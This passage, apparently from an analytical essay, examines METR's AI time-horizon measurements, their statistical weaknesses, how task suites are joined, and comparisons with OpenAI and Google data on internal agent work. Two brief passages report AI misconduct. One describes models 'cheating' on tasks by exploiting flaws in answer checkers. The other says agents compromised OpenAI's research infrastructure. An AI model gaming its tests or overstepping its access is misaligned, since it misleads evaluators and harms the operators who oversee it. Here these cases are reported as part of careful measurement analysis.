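Neither test would show that equal steps are equally *valuable*. Showing that requires a quantity measured outside the tests in its own unit, such as the money or working hours that each new model saves. If ten points on the ECI brought the same proportional saving at the bottom of the scale as at the top, its spacing would have an economic meaning. Lewis considers money the least bad measure for this reason, though it also reflects prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt a product. Extrapolation can be unreliable even with a natural unit. One reader replied that if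 Anthropic's revenue kept growing on its current trend, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Measuring temperature once posed the same problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand at exactly the same rate, so thermometers made with them give slightly different readings, and comparing more thermometers could not show which scale was right. Physicists solved the problem by gradually refining their instruments and their theory of heat together. AI research has no comparable theory of capability, so for now an acceleration is most convincing when it appears on several reasonable scales, including the success rates themselves.

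## What happens to the trend when models reach the end of the test

On an ordinary benchmark, the trend flattens as scores approach the maximum. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1, in 2025, scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is nearly impossible without cheating, and the last gains had to be small however much the models improved.

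METR's time horizon has no maximum score. When models start to solve the longest tasks, their estimated horizons keep rising, but the uncertainty grows quickly. The newest model then has the least certain horizon on the chart, even though the first and last models affect the trend's slope most.

### Why the upper limit disappears

If a model succeeds at a share p of the tasks of length t, METR's curve implies a 50% horizon of

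h = t · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

METR's 50% and 80% horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people up to 30 hours. With β = 0.6, a model that succeeds at 40% of 30-hour tasks has a horizon of 15 hours, and one that succeeds at 60% has a horizon of 59 hours. If the suite had ten tasks of that length, succeeding at six instead of four would raise the estimated horizon from 15 hours to 59. Tasks of 100 or 200 hours would narrow the range, because the model would fail most of them and those failures would show where its ability ends.

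Running the same tasks more often adds little precision. METR runs each task six times, and GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours and failed every time on another third. Precision therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks. TH1.1 has about 230, in about 80 families of similar tasks, and only 31 take eight hours or more. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

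### One model under several methods

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR examined how far its results depended on its own choices of method. It began with the mistake it had corrected on 3 March. The fit should choose the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most probable. METR's program had instead maximised

10 · (log-likelihood) − β²

where the log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the results. The β² term penalised steep curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat.

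This matters most at the ends of the chart, as an invented example shows. Suppose a strong model succeeds at 70% of three-hour tasks. Its horizon is 10.1 hours with β = 0.7 and 12.3 hours with β = 0.6, because the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model that succeeds at 30% of ten-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers the horizon from 3.0 minutes to 2.4. The penalty therefore tended to raise the newest horizons and lower the oldest, which is why the correction had its largest effect, up to 20%, on recent models.

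The corrected curve has a similar weakness. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. If the curve gives success a probability of 99.9%, one failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, ten times as much as a failure at even odds. The fit reduces these penalties by flattening the whole curve. METR demonstrated this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the changed results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled.

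METR then tried 11 other ways of turning success rates into a horizon. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, some used different S-shaped curves, and others, such as a rolling average, assumed no particular formula. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. To compare the methods, METR hid all of a model's results on one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model gave the best predictions. METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 under that method. The method's accuracy is a good reason to take the lower figure seriously, though the test didn't include tasks longer than those in the suite.

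The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. The problem statements and solutions for 34 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. When METR excluded these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research problems. On four of its five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

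Anthropic said it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Claude Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on other tasks of this type, where the goal is to optimise some measured quantity. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. If so, excluding the public tasks doesn't correct an error, but the 12-hour figure still depends heavily on one kind of work.

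| Method for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Estimated noise in task lengths removed | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, estimated noise removed | 5 h 20 min |

All these figures fall in the lower part of METR's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the effects of the choices of method don't look like random scatter around 12 hours. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice of method, and its interval already includes the uncertainty from task selection.

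### Adding noise in order to remove it

Two rows of the table depend on a correction for errors in the task lengths. METR used tasks that several people completed to calculate that about 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Where its researchers had to estimate the length instead, about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

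Errors in recorded task lengths matter most for the longest tasks in the suite. Suppose many tasks really take 10 hours, but some are recorded as shorter and others as longer. The tasks recorded at 20 or 30 hours will include a good number of these 10-hour tasks. A model that solves them seems to have solved much longer tasks than it did. Failures on tasks recorded at more than 30 hours would offset this error, but the suite has no such tasks.

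METR cannot remove the errors, since it doesn't know the true lengths. It therefore used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which makes the data worse in a controlled way. METR multiplied the task lengths by random factors, created 200 noisier datasets at each level of added noise and estimated the horizon again from each. It then fitted

new horizon / observed horizon = e^(kλ)

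where λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise METR believes is already there. At λ = 0 the data are as observed, and λ = 1 adds the same amount of noise again. Setting λ to −1 extrapolates back to data without noise.

For Claude Opus 4.6, k is about 0.45. Adding the same amount of noise again raised the horizon by about 56% on average, so removing the existing noise should divide it by 1.56, which gives 7 hours 38 minutes. At roughly this level of added noise, though, 95% of the individual datasets gave results between no change and a 150% increase, so the same calculation gives a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. METR's rough summary for leading models is a reduction of about 30%, with very high uncertainty.

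Another reason for caution is that the formula's curve has support only where λ is positive. METR also tried a simpler check, treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, and some remained above eight hours, so a few implausibly long estimates at the top of the suite are not the main reason for the long horizons.

### How an error in the level becomes an error in the rate

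Errors shared by all models don't affect the trend's slope, but noise in the task lengths inflates the newest models' horizons and leaves earlier ones about right. In METR's calculation, this noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5.

If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 30% lower than estimated and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is unchanged, the number of doublings between the two models falls from 2.4 to about 1.9, and the doubling time rises from 113 days to about 144. The original estimate would then overstate the rate of progress by more than a quarter.

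Over a few months, the choice of tasks alone can determine whether progress looks extraordinary. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, whose corrected horizon was 293 minutes. On the full suite, the doubling time between the two models was about two months. On the private tasks alone, it would have been about four and a half months if Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had stayed at 293 minutes, close to METR's estimate for the years since 2023. If that horizon had been up to 10% higher or lower, the doubling time would have been between three and a half and six months.

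A 30% error in the last level is about half a doubling. An error of that size cannot create or remove the long-run exponential trend, which covers many doublings, but is large compared with the disputed changes in rate. A line fitted to the last year's models is therefore least reliable when those models are near the end of the suite.

### Readings past the end of TH1.1

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A lower limit like this is informative, but the usual method of fitting a trend line cannot use it.

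Treating a result of "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 hours biases the slope downwards. Suppose a developer releases a model every quarter, and the horizons start at 4 hours and double every six months. The eighth model has a true horizon of about 45 hours. If the tester can only record 16 hours for the last four models, the fitted line has a slope of 1.2 doublings a year instead of 2. The doubling time appears to be ten months, although it was six throughout. If an analyst leaves such models out instead, the trend misses any unusually large advance, because models are excluded for performing well.

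A better method is to calculate how probable each possible trend line makes a horizon above 16 hours, and to combine that probability with the line's fit to the other models. Statisticians call a value *censored* when it is known only to be above some limit. The censored value for Claude Mythos Preview adds little information. Growth from 12 to 16 hours in two months corresponds to a doubling time of just under five months, so a horizon above 16 hours is compatible with that pace or any faster one. This is evidence against a sharp slowdown, but it fits METR's doubling times of 131 days and 89 days equally well, as it does the much faster growth that some people inferred from Mythos's other scores.

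In June, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it passes a task without doing it as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that checks the answer. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the scores.

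Counting a cheating run as a failure fits the purpose of the test, since the model did not do the work. But this may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Counting the run as a success may overstate its ability. Discarding the run makes the remaining set too easy if models cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise solve.

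This decision matters far more near the end of a suite than in the middle, because the cheating affects the few tasks that limit the horizon. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress even at METR's fastest rate. Compared with Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours about four months earlier, the lowest figure implies that the frontier hardly moved, the middle one that it doubled about every seven weeks, and the highest that it doubled in less than four weeks. METR did not consider these figures robust. A trend line should not treat any of them as an ordinary score, and averaging them would only hide the disagreement.

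### The longer tasks of November 2026

The obvious remedy is a suite with longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Three attempts at each of ten such tasks would cost at least $240,000, even if everyone finished. Experienced programmers would also have to set aside a month, and many would need to leave their jobs.

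According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the longer tasks that METR added on 20 November 2026, known as TH2, are estimates. If these estimates are about as accurate as the earlier ones, a single task's length could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Independent errors of that size partly average out over many tasks, but a shared tendency to overestimate very long projects would not. If the estimates were all 50% too high, every horizon that depends on them would be about 0.6 doublings too long.

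METR's update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). This is between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so it is consistent with the recent exponential trend continuing. It is weaker evidence about whether the pace has changed, because the January estimates used a different suite and predate the March correction.

Kinniment and colleagues also report a combined index, the MCI, alongside the horizons. An index can include results from tasks for which human completion time means little, which becomes more important as tasks grow longer and less alike. However, the index isn't measured in hours, so one has to convert its rate of change before comparing it with a doubling time.

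The new material includes tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. Its researchers scored the designs, and Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long worked on AI evaluation, was not surprised by the weak results. He welcomed the more creative tests but thought a fuller understanding would need much more work.

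These results show that the models' ability is low, but not yet that it is improving slowly. A test that every model fails is as uninformative about the speed of improvement as one that every model passes. Suppose two successive generations of models each produce no useful designs in 20 attempts. The true success rate of either generation could be as high as 14%, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 10% without anyone noticing. METR would need to give partial credit, or use easier versions of the same kind of task, to measure progress before the first success.

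### Joining an old suite to a new one

When models reach the end of a test suite, a long trend has to continue on another one. The two suites can differ in level, for example if the new one gives every model a horizon that is 30% lower, which produces a false jump where the suites meet. They can also differ in stretch, meaning that one doubling on the old suite corresponds to more or less than one doubling on the new one. This produces a false acceleration or slowdown that lasts as long as the new suite is in use.

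In this invented series, a developer releases a model every six months, and each release exactly doubles the horizon measured on the old suite. The scores are base-2 logarithms of the horizon in minutes. On the new suite, the same improvement counts as 1.25 doublings.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Joined at model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 6.75 | 7 |
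| 5 | | 8 | 8.25 |
| 6 | | 9.25 | 9.5 |
| 7 | | 10.5 | 10.75 |

If model 4 is the only model scored on both suites, an analyst would add 0.25 to all the new scores so that the two scores for that model match. The joined series has no jump and looks convincing, but its rate rises from 2 doublings a year to 2.5 where the suites meet. Joining the suites this way can also hide a real speedup. If improvement sped up by 25%, and each doubling on the old suite counted as only 0.8 doublings on the new one, the joined line would be straight.

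Model 3 makes the problem visible, because the gain from model 3 to model 4 is 1 on the old suite and 1.25 on the new one. The analyst can remove the false acceleration by dividing the new suite's gains by 1.25.

METR's line from 2019 has a join of this kind between the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and the TH1.1 horizons of later models. The rate since 2023 was 1.18 times the rate since 2019 on the original suite, and 1.5 times on the joined series. The three old models' horizons probably depend mostly on very short tasks that are in both suites, so retesting the models might change little. But the apparent acceleration still grew a good deal when the tasks changed, even though the models and their true abilities were largely the same in both comparisons. METR attributes most of the changes in the horizons to the tasks and random noise, and relatively little to its new testing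 software.

The same issue affects the newest doubling time. The move to TH1.1 shortened METR's doubling time for models since 2023 by a factor of 1.26. If the change to TH2 alone shortened doubling times by the same factor again, 3.6 months on TH2 would correspond to about 4.5 months on TH1.1, slightly longer than METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months). Nothing indicates that TH2 has this effect, but a comparison of the two doubling times has to rule out an effect of this size.

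To rule this out, the tester needs scores on both suites from several models that span a wide range of ability. If each suite's score for a model has an independent error of a quarter of a doubling, eight shared models spaced evenly over five doublings would determine the stretch to within about 0.15, which is enough to detect a stretch of 1.25. Three models spread over a doubling and a half would determine it only to within about 0.67, which is too imprecise to detect a stretch of that size.

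All the shared models also have to be in the range that both suites measure well. TH1.1 becomes unreliable above 16 hours, so going five doublings below that means including models with half-hour horizons. With β = 0.6, a half-hour model would succeed at about 7% of 40-hour tasks, or one or two in 20, which is too few to estimate its horizon from long tasks alone. A new suite therefore needs to keep plenty of intermediate-length tasks from the old one. But those tasks shouldn't be the only link between the suites, because results on identical tasks will match whether or not the longer tasks follow the same scale.

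Models that were never at the frontier can also serve as shared models. In January, METR left out some models that were far from the frontier at their release because they were unlikely to change the trend. But for joining two suites, a small, cheap model released last month is as useful as a two-year-old leader with the same horizon, because only its scores on the two suites matter, not its release date. Testers could therefore add more shared models fairly easily, and could do so before the best new models exceed the old suite's range.

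## Whether growth on benchmarks matches growth on real work

Even if METR joins its new suite to the old one well, both consist of test tasks, and most people care more about what AI can do at work. A benchmark may overstate how capable AI is at real work, how fast that capability grows, or both. If models' horizons on a benchmark are always 30 times their horizons on real work, the benchmark overstates the level but not the growth rate, because both horizons double equally fast. If the ratio rises from 30 to 60 within a year, the benchmark horizon has doubled one more time than the real one, so the benchmark overstates the growth rate too.

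### Naam's comparison

Naam made both claims in November 2026. By then, OpenAI and Google had begun to publish how often AI succeeds at tasks from their own staff, and he thinks forecasters should now rely on such data. He doesn't blame forecasters for using benchmarks when they had nothing else, and he calls the real capabilities impressive. But he argues that benchmarks favour tidier problems than people face at work, because a machine must be able to mark each task as passed or failed.

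His comparison uses 80% horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds four times in five. He estimates these at about nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. The horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by a factor of more than 100.

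Naam estimates the six and nine hours from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from direct tests, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. If the score or the conversion is off by five points, the 33-fold gap becomes 17-fold or 66-fold. The latest METR result he cites is an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's staff had newer models by October, so comparing equally recent models would probably show a gap larger than 15-fold.

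### What OpenAI and Google measured

The company data come from three publications. The earliest, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September and covers January to July. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would need for each task that researchers gave to coding agents, and to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If 40 tasks in 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, this method gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

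In the September data, a task could count as a success even if a human helped. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one intervention. The November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), reports the share of tasks that agents complete on their own, which means without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. From March to October, this share rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

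Naam mentions that OpenAI updated its methodology between the two posts, and the difference in how they treat help is enough to make combining their figures unsafe. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of long tasks, with help in half of those successes. The success rate is 50% if helped tasks count and 25% if they don't. An analyst who took July's figure from the first post and October's from the second could report a large drop that never happened. Naam's comparison of June with October avoids this problem because the November data cover both months.

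Google published its chart with Gemini 4 Argon, a model Kavukcuoglu announced on 30 September (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). The chart covers only one period, so it is evidence about the level but can't show a rate of change. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, with humans still involved even as parts of the work are automated. This supports Naam's view that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI currently contributes to research.

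The success rate of agents at OpenAI also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and test models. According to the report, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI measures a rise of 14 points a year for the frontier.

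### A constant gap is a delay

A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work grow as fast as those on benchmarks, they reach any given length five doubling times after those on benchmarks do. That is 22 months at METR's January estimate of 131 days per doubling, or 18 months at its November estimate of about 110.

Part of the gap may also come from timing different people. METR bases its task lengths on the times of outsiders, which can be 5 to 18 times as long as those of people who know the code. If OpenAI's classifier estimated times for its own researchers, accounting for this difference alone would reduce the gap from 33 to between 2 and 7. Naam acknowledges the difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, and says the *AI 2027* forecasters also knew of it.

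AI performance can also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. A software benchmark could therefore measure performance on software tasks reasonably well and still be a poor guide to performance across a researcher's whole working day.

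Even so, forecasts based on the benchmark trend would be too optimistic if AI systems improved more slowly on real work. If the 80% horizon at OpenAI doubled only once a year, it would take almost five years to go from 16 minutes to eight hours, compared with 21 months at 131 days per doubling. Naam's claim about the rate therefore matters more for forecasts than his factor of 33.

### What four months of data can show

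Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. By his rule of thumb of five index points per doubling, Epoch AI's 14 points a year correspond to a doubling time of 130 days, and OpenAI's 16.4 points to 111 days. At either rate, the horizon should have doubled about once between June and October. The case for a slower rate therefore rests on a shortfall of about one doubling, or less if the real horizon grew at all.

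The success rates in OpenAI's November post allow a rough check over a longer period. If the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), METR's logistic curve passes through both success rates in each month and gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
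| Slope β of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | ×2.6 |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | ×1.3 |

In this calculation, the 50% horizon doubles about every five months. METR's two doubling times would give growth by a factor of 3.1 or 3.9 over the same seven months, so the gap at 50% widens a little. The 80% horizon hardly changes, so the gap there widens by a factor of more than two. Naam's conclusion is therefore much stronger for 80% horizons than for 50% ones.

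The level depends on this choice too. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), METR's November results show that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table, a gap of four doublings instead of five.

The 80% figure in the table is also uncertain, even though it happens to match Naam's adjusted estimate, because it extends the curve to tasks about a tenth as long as the shorter group. If October's success rates had been 48% and 33%, the 80% horizon would have been 34 minutes, and with 44% and 37% it would have been under four minutes. With the same changes, the 50% horizon would have stayed between about 1.6 and 2.6 hours. Success rates on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

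Errors of two percentage points can easily occur. In September, OpenAI's graph left out data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. With 50 sessions, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Reducing that to 2 percentage points takes about 600 sessions.

### When staff choose the tasks

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as models improve. In its September post, OpenAI reported that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the shift toward high-level tasks, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

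In this invented example, all the tasks take a person three hours, but some are routine and others hard:

| | Success on routine tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of routine tasks | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Better model, harder requests | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Old model, easier requests | 60% | 10% | 95% | 57.5% |

The better model gains 15 points on both kinds of task, but measured success stays at 50% because staff trust it with harder work. Measured success on real work can therefore stay flat while models improve rapidly. The last row shows the opposite error, where measured success rises although the model is the same, because staff learn which requests fail and stop making them.

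OpenAI's data give reasons to suspect both errors. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. Monitoring and technical help were among the uses that grew most between January and August, and agents also do best at them. If monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of tasks, with success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for everything else, overall success would rise from 30% to 41% even if the models didn't improve. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

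Ambiguous requests especially affect an 80% horizon. If 5% of requests are impossible to satisfy, a model has to succeed at 84% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If 10% are impossible, it needs 89%. With October's slope, an increase from 5% to 10% would cut the measured 80% horizon almost in half, enough to account for nearly all of the doubling missing from Naam's comparison. At 20%, the 80% horizon would be zero for every model. Naam's adjustment allows for such requests, but it would have to vary by month to capture an increase. One would expect requests to get vaguer as staff hand over more open-ended work.

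Conditions at OpenAI also changed midway through those four months, in ways that would not have affected METR's tests. On 20 July, after agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that runs training environments and restored it with tighter restrictions. Teams had to rearrange their work, and agents may have failed more often in the unfamiliar, more restricted system. Researchers also moved to safety projects, and documented working time on those projects rose by 77% from January to September.

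In October, the average OpenAI researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, 11 times as much as in May. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help combined with a 2024 model. The growth in hours isn't a measure of capability, because an agent that works all night and fails still adds to the total. But people evidently get a lot of value from agents that can't reliably finish a half-hour task alone, and an 80% horizon for unaided work doesn't capture that value.

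### How METR's tasks differ from ordinary work

METR's researchers described the gap long before Naam measured it. In the January note, METR says its tasks differ from real ones mainly because they need little knowledge of an existing codebase, have clear goals, and are less "messy". AI companies can also use automatically graded tasks for reinforcement learning, so it is hard to build ones that don't overstate performance at work. METR warns that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.

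Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the original study, which scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a single mistake has serious consequences or the environment changes while the model works. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. This is a strong objection to the headline estimate of how capable models are. However, Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of improvement on the messier and the tidier tasks. This is only partial reassurance about office work, because even the messier tasks could be graded automatically and involved no other people or agents.

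In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025), METR's Joel Becker called straight lines on a logarithmic chart a useful default for forecasts because they had persisted through large changes in scale, though he allowed for breaks in either direction. That is a reason to expect benchmark growth to continue, but it doesn't show that performance on real work grows at the same pace. METR also found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which thezvi considers consistent with what the companies say about themselves. But METR measured that speed largely with an index of benchmarks, so this finding doesn't show that performance on real work kept pace either.

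According to METR's note, practical benefits might grow more slowly than horizons because doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. If a model needs half as many interventions but fails in more complicated ways, each intervention takes longer. The weak results on judgement in METR's November update fit this concern, since people may still have to do the parts of a project that require judgement.

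### Data that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would come from running each new model on the same sample of real tasks, so that changes in what staff delegate could not affect the result. A company could draw 400 tasks from a month of its researchers' work, including tasks they had not delegated to AI, and save the code and data as they were when the work began. Experts would define success in writing beforehand. Every model would have the same tools and no help, and the graders would not know which model had produced which answer.

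With October's slope, one doubling of the horizon would raise success on tasks of two to four hours from 46% to 57%. Suppose an old and a new model attempt the same 400 tasks, and 15% are solved only by the new model and 5% only by the old one. The net gain is 10 points with a standard error of about 2, compared with 3.5 if each model had a separate sample of 400 tasks. If all the tasks took two to four hours, the company could therefore detect one doubling within about four months. To measure 80% horizons, the sample would also need many shorter tasks, and impossible requests would have to be removed.

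The sample would become outdated, because researchers' work changes and models would eventually solve most of its tasks. The company would have to add new tasks regularly and run some old models on them, as METR needs to do when it combines two task suites. It would also have to keep the tasks out of its training data.

If the company's researchers and METR's contractors both completed some of the same tasks, the ratio of their times would show how much of the 33-fold gap comes from familiarity with the code. Running the same models on METR's suite and on the fixed sample would then show whether the remaining gap stays constant or widens from one model to the next.
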